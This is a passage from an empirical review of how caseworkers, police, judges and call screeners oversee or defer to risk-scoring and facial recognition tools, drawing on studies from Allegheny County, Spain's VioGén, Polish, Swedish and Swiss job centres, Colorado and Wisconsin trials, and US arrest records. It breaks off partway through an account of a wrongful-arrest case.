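When the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, the software used two models. One predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home, and the other whether someone would report the child again. Call screeners saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. Only the removal score could trigger a mandatory flag, which made investigation the default.

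Because of the glitch, some of the software's queries to county databases returned zero when the family did have a record. Researchers later recalculated the score that the software would have shown the screener if it had worked as designed. This score is called the correct score below, but it could still be a poor prediction of what would happen to the child.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers screening decisions from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding reports that the law required the county to investigate. Screeners sent about 45 percent of the remaining reports for investigation both before and after the tool arrived, but the mix of reports they chose changed. Among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58 percent before the tool to 71 percent after.

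The researchers then compared reports with similar displayed scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of the reports whose correct score was higher, and only around 30 percent of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. Nobody had shown them the correct score, so they must have had other evidence of risk.

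Social workers' later visits to the families support this. Among investigated reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the county provided services in more than half of those that the tool had scored too low, and in 15 percent of the others.

In 2022 the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, published a fuller analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. It compares 12,680 reports from before the tool's introduction with 10,946 from afterwards. Its rates differ from those in the first paper, so the two sets of figures should not be mixed, but the pattern is similar. Screeners investigated 77 percent of the reports that warranted a flag, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of the rest, down from 61 percent. The researchers found no such shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016, which makes it more likely that the tool caused the change.

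The second paper also gives the number of flags that the glitch affected:

| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score warranted a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not warrant a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The glitch hid more than two-thirds of the flags that screeners should have seen, but screeners investigated the reports with missing flags about as often as those whose flags appeared. This was easier because most of the errors were small. Only a tenth of all displayed scores were wrong by more than five points, so many of the reports with missing flags still had fairly high scores.

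The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. In the first paper, screeners investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports and 57 percent of those with a mistaken flag. The difference is in the right direction, but if the 57 percent came from roughly 41 reports, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the difference could be chance.

The second paper offers tentative evidence of over-reliance on the flags. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that a mistaken flag more than doubled the odds of an investigation, after adjusting for the correct score, the type of allegation, the month and the screener. The p-value was 0.02, which missed the threshold of 0.01 they had set. Investigations that followed a mistaken flag seemed less likely to lead to services or a reopened case.

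### Why the glitch is evidence of real oversight

Allegheny's screeners departed from low scores most often when those scores were too low, whereas under nominal oversight, reviewers' disagreements with a tool have little to do with its mistakes. The screeners were probably not ignoring the tool either, since their decisions had moved towards its scores in the before-and-after comparison.

However, the researchers could partly predict which scores the glitch would distort from other information about the case. Families whose records it dropped may have been in more danger than their correct scores indicated, and the allegations against them may have been more alarming. In that case, screeners could have responded to what they heard on the phone without noticing that a score looked wrong. This would still protect the child, but it would be weaker evidence that screeners could check the tool.

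The screeners also do not seem to have found the fault itself. They saw only a score, and the researchers think that showing them the data behind it might have let them spot the glitch. It might also have discouraged them from opening the original records. A county whose staff correct many individual scores may therefore still need someone else to find out why the scores are wrong.

In these data, human review also led to a smaller racial disparity than the tool's scores alone would have. After the tool was introduced, screeners investigated 62 percent of reports involving Black children and 53 percent of the others, a gap of 9 points. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent, a gap of 15 points. The 9-point gap was still no smaller than the one before the tool arrived.

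De-Arteaga and colleagues identify several conditions that probably helped. Screeners had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the correct entries. Many had learned to read those records before the tool existed. Staff who have only worked with a score might be less able to do without it.

The result applies best to similar mistakes, in which a tool lacks a fact that the reviewer can see. It is much less informative about a tool that has all the facts but gives one of them too much weight, because nothing in the file would then contradict the score. The records also stop 17 months after launch. Staff whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed some years later thought they disagreed with the tool less than they once had, so staff oversight may have weakened since the glitch.

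### VioGén and the 95 percent figure

Spanish police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to assess the risk to women who report violence by a current or former partner. In the version introduced in 2019, an officer interviews the woman and marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. Women at the lowest levels may get little more than follow-up calls, while those at the highest may get a round-the-clock guard.

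According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. An officer who thinks the level is too high has to keep it, and the case then counts as agreement with the system. At this stage, officers can correct only risk levels that are too low, which are the mistakes that leave a woman without protection.

Spanish police reportedly keep VioGén's automatic score in 95 percent of cases. Eticas, an algorithm-auditing organisation, attributes this figure to Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also cites a 2014 study. In 2024, Spanish officials told The New York Times that police accept the scores about 95 percent of the time, according to an article that The Star reprinted. By 2025, a follow-up article presented the figure as the newspaper's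 own finding.

The officials may have had new data, in which case officers' behaviour had hardly changed in a decade, or they may have been repeating the thesis, which describes an earlier version of the tool. Without dated figures, nobody can tell whether officers came to rely too heavily on the scores over time or kept nearly all of them from the start. Eticas also writes in one place that 95 percent of *officers* leave the score unchanged. This differs from a 95 percent agreement rate, which could mean that every officer raises one score in twenty or that a few officers raise many.

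An experienced officer could have good reasons to trust VioGén. In a 2017 study by one of its creators, the tool's "area under the curve" was between 0.658 and 0.8, according to AlgorithmWatch. This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a woman who suffers another attack than to one who does not, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. The officer has also already used judgment to decide which indicators are present, and may have nothing to add after the software weighs them.

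The figures on homicides offer some support for this view. The New York Times found judicial reports that gave the risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56 percent, at negligible or low risk. But those two levels made up 87 to 94 percent of active cases between 2015 and 2021, according to the official statistics that Eticas reproduces. The higher levels, with roughly a tenth of the cases, therefore accounted for 44 percent of the deaths. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different years and groups of women, but the scores seem to carry information about danger.

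This does not justify officers' readiness to accept low scores. More than half of the 98 women had a low score, and an officer's power to raise the level matters most in such cases. The interior ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. Officers could hardly have foreseen those killings, but they do not account for every case.

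Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police near Madrid in January 2022 and received a low risk score. He killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours had heard her screams, but they told The New York Times that police never interviewed them. Without their account, an officer would have had less reason to question the score. A record of whether the officer changed the score would not reveal such earlier failures to gather evidence.

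Officers are short of both experience and time. Eticas reports that only 2,000 of the 27,000 officers who monitored VioGén cases specialised in gender violence. A police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advises the programme, defends the tool partly because it can help a young officer with little experience to recognise danger, but such an officer is also the least likely to notice when a score is wrong. Eticas repeats another researcher's claim that officers relied on the scores more when the pandemic increased their workload. The claim would fit Lipsky's theory of frontline work, but Eticas gives no figures to support it.

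Judges, who are supposed to be a further check, may rely on the same score. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal history. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 a court held the state liable for failing to assess her risk and protect her adequately.

The ministry has changed the software more visibly than the officers' role. In 2019 it added a second calculation, for the risk of homicide, which can automatically raise a woman's risk level. The same creator of the tool says the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. Bovens and Zouridis would see this as discretion moving from officers to system designers.

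The 2025 overhaul, called VioGén 2, continued in that direction. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, police must enter more information, and agencies can share information more easily. Some women will also receive personalised protection plans. These changes may make the scores more accurate and the mistakes less harmful, but they don't specify when an officer should raise a score or give the ministry a way to check whether officers raise the right ones. Eticas had recommended that officers justify their decision in writing even when they keep the score, which would at least create a record for the 95 percent of cases in which they do.

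### Polish job centres

Clerks in Poland's job centres overrode their tool far less often. From 2014 to 2019, they asked each unemployed person a set of questions, and a computer used the answers to assign one of three profiles, which determined what kinds of help the person could get. Clerks were allowed to change the profile, but they did so in 0.58 percent of cases, according to official figures.

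An agreement rate this high limits how many of the tool's errors the clerks can have caught. Suppose the tool assigned the wrong profile to 5 percent of people. In 10,000 cases, there would be 500 mistakes and 58 overrides. Even if every override were correct, the clerks would have caught only about 12 percent of the mistakes. Their oversight could have been effective only if the tool was almost never wrong or if the clerks were correcting its errors in some other way.

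Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska, a sociologist who studied the system, explains the clerks' behaviour through a combination of policy, organisational, professional and technological factors. Each can give a clerk a reason to leave the profile alone:

- *Policy*: when rules tie services to a profile, changing the profile also changes what a person can receive, so the clerk may have to defend the decision.
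- *Organisation*: a clerk with a queue of people waiting has little time to reconsider a result, and may expect questions from a manager about exceptions.
- *Profession*: a clerk whose main work is registering people may feel less qualified to contradict an assessment than a trained counsellor would.
- *Technology*: if the computer calculates the profile from answers that the clerk types in, a clerk who wants a different profile can enter different answers.

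The first three factors would produce genuine deference, while the fourth could hide disagreement, as it did when Wisconsin caseworkers changed children's ratings. Official override figures don't distinguish deference from hidden disagreement. To tell them apart, a ministry would have to compare the recorded answers with the interviews, or check whether clerks often revised answers just before the computer produced the final profile.

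Because these factors combine, a single reform might fail. Giving clerks more time would not help much if they still felt unqualified to disagree, and training would not help if managers treated every changed profile as a problem.

### Swedish caseworkers who overrode a better allocation

More overrides are not always better. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied the tool that Sweden's employment service adopted after the one in Assadi and Lundin's survey. The tool predicts how likely a newly registered jobseeker is to find work, then recommends either that the person look for work alone or that the service offer a programme, such as job-search coaching or vocational training. A caseworker meets the person remotely and makes the final decision.

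Rambjer judged the 2022 decisions by need, since the government wants programmes to go to people who would otherwise remain unemployed, and by efficiency, or how much the allocation raises employment overall. These criteria can conflict, because someone with very poor prospects may gain nothing from a coaching course, while someone with better prospects may need only a little help to get a job. A caseworker could therefore be right to override an accurate prediction.

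The caseworkers are hard to evaluate because nobody observes how a person who entered a programme would have done without it. Rambjer's solution depends on the booking system. Jobseekers choose a time for their first meeting, and the service then assigns caseworkers more or less at random. Each caseworker should therefore see a similar mix of people, even though some offer programmes much more often than others. Rambjer used these differences between caseworkers to estimate what would have happened if they had followed every recommendation.

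To measure need, Rambjer used the employment rate among people whom caseworkers left to search for work alone. For a given number of programme places, this rate should be higher if the places went to those who needed them. Caseworkers' decisions made it 1.3 percentage points (2.2 percent) lower than if they had strictly followed the tool. Only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the tool.

They also did worse on efficiency. Jobseekers whose caseworkers departed from the recommendations more often were less likely to be employed later. This remained true when Rambjer excluded people who were still in a programme at follow-up, so the lower employment was not simply due to more people still being in courses.

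Poor predictions by caseworkers are one possible cause of the losses. The service requires caseworkers to record a reason when they reject a programme recommendation, and Rambjer examined the cases where they cited a high chance of finding work. Their choices in these cases were better than random. Rambjer concludes that poor prediction alone is unlikely to explain the losses, and that caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims too. But caseworkers could do better than random and still predict less accurately than the tool, so weaker predictions may still account for much of the losses.

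Fairness may have been one of those other aims. The tool recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers, whether or not they had noticed this imbalance, reduced it by offering more programmes to people born in Sweden. Their correction lowered employment among the Swedish-born and did not change it among immigrants.

The study covers only the service's central offices. Jobseekers who need an interpreter or have no electronic identification go to local offices, where a caseworker may learn more that is missing from the tool's data. The central caseworkers also acted within their documented role, which let them use their own judgment. The results are a reason to reconsider how much discretion that role should include.

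### What separates the four

| | What staff could know that the tool did not | What an override cost | Whether errors could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | What the caller said, and records that the glitch had dropped | A supervisor's approval to close a flagged report, but nothing comparable to investigate a low-scoring one | Partly, through recalculated scores and visits to the families investigated |
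| VioGén | Details beyond the questionnaire, if the officer had time to find them | Raising a score committed police to more protection, and lowering it was forbidden | Partly, through later attacks that someone reported |
| Poland | Anything in the interview that the questions did not cover | Time, and possibly having to justify the change | Rarely, since nobody saw how a person would have fared with another profile |
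| Sweden | What the jobseeker said in a remote meeting | A recorded reason for rejecting a programme recommendation | Not in single cases, but on average, because of the random allocation |

The four systems differ in too many ways for the table to isolate a cause. Still, the contrast between Allegheny and Sweden suggests that extra information helps most when it fills a specific gap in the tool's data. A screener who reads that a family has a long history of reports knows that a very low score is odd. A caseworker who finds a jobseeker confident and well prepared also learns something new, but that impression may be a poor predictor of whether the person will find work.

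Override rules also differed within the Allegheny office. Screeners could investigate a low-scoring report on their own authority, but they needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged one. They corrected many scores that were too low, while the second paper found signs of over-reliance on the flags. This is weak evidence that the approval rule caused the difference, because there were only 41 mistaken flags, but it is consistent with the pressure not to override that Allegheny's staff later described to interviewers.

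Staff also need to find out when they were wrong. Sweden's central offices do not assign jobseekers a personal caseworker, and the service assigns each follow-up meeting separately. A caseworker who wrongly leaves someone to search alone will probably never meet that person again. Rambjer could detect the harm from such decisions across thousands of cases, but the caseworkers had little opportunity to learn from them.

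## Randomised trials in agencies and in the laboratory

Rambjer could compare Swedish caseworkers because a booking system happened to assign jobseekers to them more or less at random. In a randomised trial, researchers randomise deliberately, using a computer to choose which cases come with a score. With enough cases, those with and without a score should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference in outcomes too large to be chance must come from the score.

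A new law or a sudden rise in child abuse reports affects both groups, so nobody has to guess, as in Kentucky, what would have happened without the reform. Random assignment also deals with the fact that staff choose when to open a score. If they open it mainly in confusing cases, those cases will turn out differently from the rest whatever the score does. Trials avoid this problem by comparing all the cases in which staff could see a score with all those in which they could not, whether or not anyone looked. If staff look in a proportion *u* of cases, and the score has no effect when nobody looks, then

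effect of seeing the score = effect of making it available / *u*.

### A child protection trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams' tool resembles the one in Douglas County and also leaves out the current allegation. Managers encouraged the teams to look at the tool's score, but no score made an investigation mandatory.

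The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. A computer assigned whole households, and families stayed in their original group if they were reported again. The Douglas County trial began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. It assigned teams on particular days rather than whole households, so the same family could appear with a score in March and without one in June. This makes long-term effects on children hard to measure.

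Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to judge the decisions by what later happened to the children. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergencies, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see a score (p = 0.046). Since teams recorded a score in at least 73 percent of these decisions, the effect of actually seeing one would be about 0.05 / 0.73, or 0.07 standard deviations.

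Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The estimate is uncertain (p = 0.068), with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 43 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. Grimon and Mills put the fall at 29 percent in a January 2025 version of the paper. They chose the six outcomes before the trial, but not how to combine them. Most of the other combinations they tried gave similar results. They detected no change in how often people reported the children again or how often the county removed them from home. The trial is good evidence that the tool did not harm children overall, and moderately good evidence that it protected some of them.

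The findings on disparities are weaker. When teams could not see the score, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had higher levels of harm than other children. These gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller when teams could see it, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which the researchers later traced to an error in their use of statistical software. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this difference largely disappeared among teams with the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

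The most surprising result is that teams with the score investigated different children, but not more of them, and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. An auditor who checked whether high scores led to investigations would have concluded that the tool had changed nothing. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent when teams did not have it. The children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also seemed to come to less harm afterwards.

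Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. When a score was available, the notes were more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely to include words such as "new" or "prior", by about 4 percentage points in each case. They infer that the score summed up the family's past and left the team more time to consider what had changed. This is plausible, but the differences are small, and the researchers chose the word lists themselves. They also could not rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about family history.

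If the explanation is right, the Douglas County transcripts, in which a high score almost never changed a decision, may understate the influence of scores. A score could affect what a team discusses without anyone citing it as a reason.

The trial also bears on whether agencies should make investigation the default for high scores, as Allegheny County does. When teams worked without the tool, the children with the top score of 20 whom they did not investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams had the tool, the figure was only 0.1, so they had apparently found most of the children whom a mandatory rule would have caught. This comparison covers few children (p = 0.070), and a rule might do more good in an office whose staff pay less attention to the score.

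Staff in Northampton County seem to have followed a score more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a 14-month trial there in which supervisors received scores for a random selection of 4,752 child referrals. The scores led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed. The supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and a risk prediction may be more useful for that than for deciding whether a particular phone call warrants a visit.

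### An effect on hotline screening that faded

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. Because of a technical limit in the county's software, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Access was not randomised, but the researchers treated this difference as a natural experiment, using records on about 130,000 referrals of individual children from 2020 to 2023.

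They report that access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk referrals and more likely to send those they accepted to a less intrusive assessment. The effects were modest. In the model with the most controls, access reduced the chance that a team accepted a very low-risk referral by 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3, so the true effect could be zero. They also report that the effects faded after the early months, even though teams' recorded use of the tool increased.

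An agency that relied on usage logs would have thought the tool was becoming more influential. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers may have begun to disregard the score, or may have learned enough from it that they no longer needed it. They also consider that its predictions may have become less accurate. If workers had learned from the score, it would still be influencing their decisions. Workers signed up for sessions according to their own schedules, so someone who had learned from the score in the morning could apply the lesson in the afternoon. The afternoon decisions would then be more like the morning ones, and the difference between sessions would shrink.

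The design makes it hard to choose between these explanations, or even to be sure of the effect. After the launch, morning teams accepted 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. One would expect the opposite if the tool reduced investigations, so the sessions probably differed in other ways. The researchers' main method requires comparing the two sessions before and after the launch, but they acknowledge that unreliable timestamps prevented them from telling the sessions apart before the launch. They also give no separate estimates for early and late months. The fading is a reason to track a tool's effect over time, but it is weak evidence of how quickly such effects disappear.

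### A judge in Dane County

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender, according to A2J Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*. The judge making the first release decision received the scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases, and only the usual information in the rest.

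*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Tentative evidence suggested that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. The overall effect may have been small because the judge could already see a defendant's age and record. As Grimon and Mills point out, the analysis covers only one judge, and judges in Kentucky and Virginia differed greatly in how they responded to scores.

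A judge's decisions can improve even if the overall release rate stays the same, because the judge may release different people. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how random assignment can reveal this even though nobody learns how detained defendants would have behaved. Suppose 1,000 defendants are in each group, with these invented results:

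| | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again | 140 | 130 |
| Released, not arrested again | 560 | 570 |
| Not released | 300 | 300 |

Because of random assignment, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would be arrested again if released. If the judge with scores released ten fewer of them, that judge must have detained ten more. By the same reasoning, the judge detained ten fewer people who would not have been arrested again. The scores therefore prevented 20 wrong decisions, even though the researchers cannot say which of the detained defendants would have been arrested again. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It also counts both kinds of mistake equally unless the researchers give them different weights.

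When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this approach to the Dane County data, they found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, whether or not the judge saw the scores. The judge's limited response to the tool therefore does not look like a failure of oversight in this court, and pressing the judge to agree with it more often might have made the decisions worse.

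### Caseworkers who helped the wrong group

Job centres in the Swiss canton of Fribourg introduced an algorithm that predicted how long each newly registered person would stay unemployed, so that those at risk of long-term unemployment could get more support early on. Caseworkers responded to the predictions in a way that nobody had planned. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed 3,183 cases from October 2013 to February 2014. The 86 caseworkers first recorded their own estimates and then saw the algorithm's prediction in a random half of cases.

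Caseworkers gave more attention to people whom the algorithm expected to find work quickly. When it predicted no more than 90 days of unemployment, showing caseworkers the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within a month by about 6 percentage points. It also raised the share who found work within three months by almost 7 points, with no sign that they ended up in worse jobs. People with predictions above 180 days got no extra meetings. An override log would not have recorded this departure from the plan, because the tool only predicted a duration and caseworkers decided how to respond.

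Arni and Körtner explain the result by fear of blame. Supervisors monitor how long people stay unemployed, but without a prediction they can't easily tell whether a long search reflects poor work by the caseworker or a difficult case. A short prediction removes that excuse. Let *b* be the number of days the caseworker expects the search to take without extra help, and *e* the proportion by which extra effort would shorten it. If the algorithm predicts *p* days and supervisors tolerate up to *κ* times the prediction, the caseworker avoids blame when

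*b*(1 − *e*) ≤ *κp*, or equivalently *e* ≥ 1 − *κp*/*b*.

If *κ* = 1.2 and the algorithm predicts a search of 60 days, supervisors will tolerate 72, so a caseworker who expects to take 90 days has to shorten the search by a fifth. If the algorithm predicts 180 days, the same caseworker needs no extra effort. A caseworker who expects 300 days and sees a prediction of 60 would have to shorten the search by 76 percent, and may decide that trying is pointless.

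The model therefore predicts the strongest response when the algorithm and the caseworker both expect a short search. In those cases, seeing the prediction raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points. In the control group, where caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not hold more early meetings with the people they expected to find work soon. This counts against the simpler explanation that caseworkers just prefer easy clients.

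Still, the researchers neither measured fear of blame nor varied whether supervisors could see the predictions. A favourable prediction might instead have persuaded caseworkers that one more meeting would be enough to get someone a job. A trial could distinguish the two explanations by hiding the predictions from supervisors in a random half of cases.

Albright argued that a recommendation protected Kentucky judges from blame because they could say they had followed it. In Fribourg, however, a prediction may have exposed caseworkers to more blame by setting a target. An agency that wants to know how a tool will affect its staff should therefore ask who will see the output and what they will use it to judge.

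The Fribourg algorithm was also very inaccurate. Its predictions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 percent. Even if caseworkers had followed the plan, much of the extra support would have gone to people who did not especially need it.

### Experiments on automation bias and selective adherence

Experimenters who invent a case can control everything a participant sees. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, used invented cases in three experiments in the Netherlands. To test for automation bias, they gave participants equivalent predictions from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that cast doubt on the prediction. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either the first experiment (605 people)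 or the second (904 people).

This result suggests that calling a prediction algorithmic did not make people defer to it more. It does not show that they checked the predictions adequately, since they could have relied too heavily on both the algorithm's and the expert's. An agency that replaces an expert's advice with a score might see no increase in deference but still have too much of it.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. A reviewer with this tendency would let through errors that fit the stereotype, and those errors most need correcting if the algorithm has learned the same prejudice from past decisions.

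The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. It again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and an algorithm had contributed to discrimination. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to bias. Civil servants might also be less prone to selective adherence, or better at recognising what a researcher hopes to see. The participants and the timing changed together, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. If the scandal was the reason, this alertness might weaken as people forget it.

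### Why trials may understate drift

Drift can take longer to appear than a trial lasts, as it did among Kentucky's judges. The Colorado trial lasted 17 months and the Fribourg data cover five, while a participant in a laboratory experiment usually makes a few decisions in one sitting. Grimon and Mills checked whether the benefits changed during their trial. Harm fell by similar amounts for children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the sample, but there was no apparent effect in the last quarter. The most likely reason is that the hospital data ended soon afterwards, leaving little time for harm to show up, although a real decline in the benefits would have produced much the same result.

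Staff also know that researchers are watching. The Colorado workers knew that a computer was withholding scores at random, which may have encouraged them to look at the scores they received. In Fribourg, caseworkers at first largely refused to fill in the questionnaire that the algorithm needed, until supervisors made it almost compulsory. Arni and Körtner limited their analysis to the months after another training session, when participation had settled at about 90 percent. This restriction was sensible for measuring how caseworkers respond to a prediction, but it leaves out the period when most of them were avoiding the tool.

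Trials can also miss the busiest parts of an agency's work. The Colorado county sent some reports to overflow teams, which did not consult the tool. Grimon and Mills excluded the 544 children in those reports from their revised analysis because the score could not have affected the decisions. The results therefore describe teams that had time to discuss a family together. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a supervisor decides the leftover referrals alone on busy days. Lipsky's theory suggests that departures from the documented role would be largest in such conditions.

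When the same workers handle cases with and without a score, as they did in Colorado and Fribourg, a trial can overstate a tool's benefit if using the tool has made them worse at judging cases without it. Suppose that when the tool arrives, workers can identify 60 of every 100 children in danger without it and 65 with it. After two years of using it, they have become worse at reading case files, and the figures are 50 and 60. A trial would put the tool's benefit at 5 children per 100 in the first month and 10 two years later, so the tool would appear twice as useful. But workers with the tool would now identify only 60, which is fewer than at the start and no more than before the tool arrived.

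These problems do not all bias trials in the same direction. Staff may learn to use a score better with experience, in which case a short trial would understate its benefits. An agency could keep withholding the score in a small random share of cases after launch and compare the results year by year. That would detect a fading effect, but detecting the loss of skill in the example requires a comparison with offices that have never had the tool. A state with dozens of offices could introduce it in a random half of them first. A county with a single hotline would instead have to measure its workers' unaided judgment before the launch and again later.

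## Arrest files and lawsuits on facial recognition

Arrest files and lawsuits have revealed several cases in which police treated a facial recognition result as proof. These sources can show what an official did with one particular output, because lawyers obtain body-camera footage and question officers under oath. A randomised trial measures a tool's average effect over many decisions and seldom records such detail.

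### How a search produces a suspect

Police usually start with a *probe image*, such as a still from a surveillance video. The software compares the face with those in a database, often of mug shots. It always returns a ranked list of similar faces, even if the database has no photo of the culprit. An examiner or detective then decides whether any of them is the person in the image.

The top candidate is the culprit only if the culprit is in the database and the software ranks them first. Suppose the culprit is in the database in 60 percent of searches, and the software ranks them first in 80 percent of those searches. The top candidate would be the culprit in 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent, of all searches. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more strangers who look like them.

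Nobody knows how often facial recognition software misidentifies people in actual police use. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos, according to The Washington Post. But Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the newspaper that nobody had independently tested it as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches. Federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as they did white men.

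Police policies therefore usually describe a match as an investigative lead. A template policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) says facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Officers have to find other evidence that connects the person to the crime. Federal investigators did this after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol by collecting phone location data and social media posts.

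### What The Washington Post counted

The Post's reporters identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition and asked how they had followed up their matches. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, but 17 of these departments gave too little detail to establish whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

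| Departments | Number | The 15 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Records detailed enough to judge | 23 | 65% |
| Shared records | 40 | 38% |
| Identified as users | 75 | 20% |

The 65 percent covers only departments with usable records. If none of the 52 departments without them had made such an arrest, the share among all 75 would be 20 percent, and if all had, it would be 89 percent. Departments that keep and share detailed records may be more careful than the rest, in which case the 65 percent is too low. But the reporters found some of the 75 through media reports, so the sample may include too many departments with known problems. The 75 are also a small part of all the departments that use facial recognition. Clearview AI, a maker of the software, told potential investors that 3,100 departments used its tools.

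The 65 percent figure is the share of departments that made at least one arrest without corroboration, not the share of arrests that lacked it. Because one such arrest put a department among the 15, a department that ran hundreds of searches had more chances to be counted than one that ran five.

At the time, the Post knew of eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Police could probably have ruled most of them out by checking alibis, tattoos or other evidence. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. By 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had counted at least 14 wrongful arrests, according to BridgeDetroit.

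These counts are probably too low, because many defendants never learn that police ran a search. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states. Police reports often said only that the suspect "has been identified", and only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure. A defendant who pleads guilty without knowing about the match is unlikely to challenge it. The known cases also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because correct matches rarely lead to lawsuits.

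One of the eight arrests followed a correct match, so a better algorithm would not have prevented it. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after the software identified him in a bank's surveillance footage. He was the man in the footage, but he was cashing his own cheque for $1,500. The bank had given police the wrong clip, and according to his lawyer, the police never checked the time of the transaction or his accounts.

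### The case against Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020, two men beat Michael Feldman, a security guard, on a train platform outside St. Louis. He suffered a brain injury and told police he remembered almost nothing. Detective Matthew Shute studied the video and asked questions at homeless shelters, but after months he had no suspect.

Shute then ran a blurry still through a database of more than 250,000 mug shots. The program's manual said the software needed a high-quality image, but a hood and a surgical mask covered part of the attacker's face. The software returned photos of several people, and Shute pursued one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four. Shute later acknowledged that Gatlin had no apparent connection to the scene. Gatlin was in the database because police had already arrested him for traffic violations and on a burglary charge that prosecutors dropped.

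In August 2021, officers showed Feldman photos of six men. He put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man, saying "I want to say it's him." The detectives did not immediately accept this choice, and Feldman soon retrieved Gatlin's photo and said he wasn't sure which of the two it was. When he mentioned that the attacker might have worn a hat, Detective Matthew Welle encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman then picked Gatlin. Welle said "Okay!" and had Feldman circle and sign the photo.

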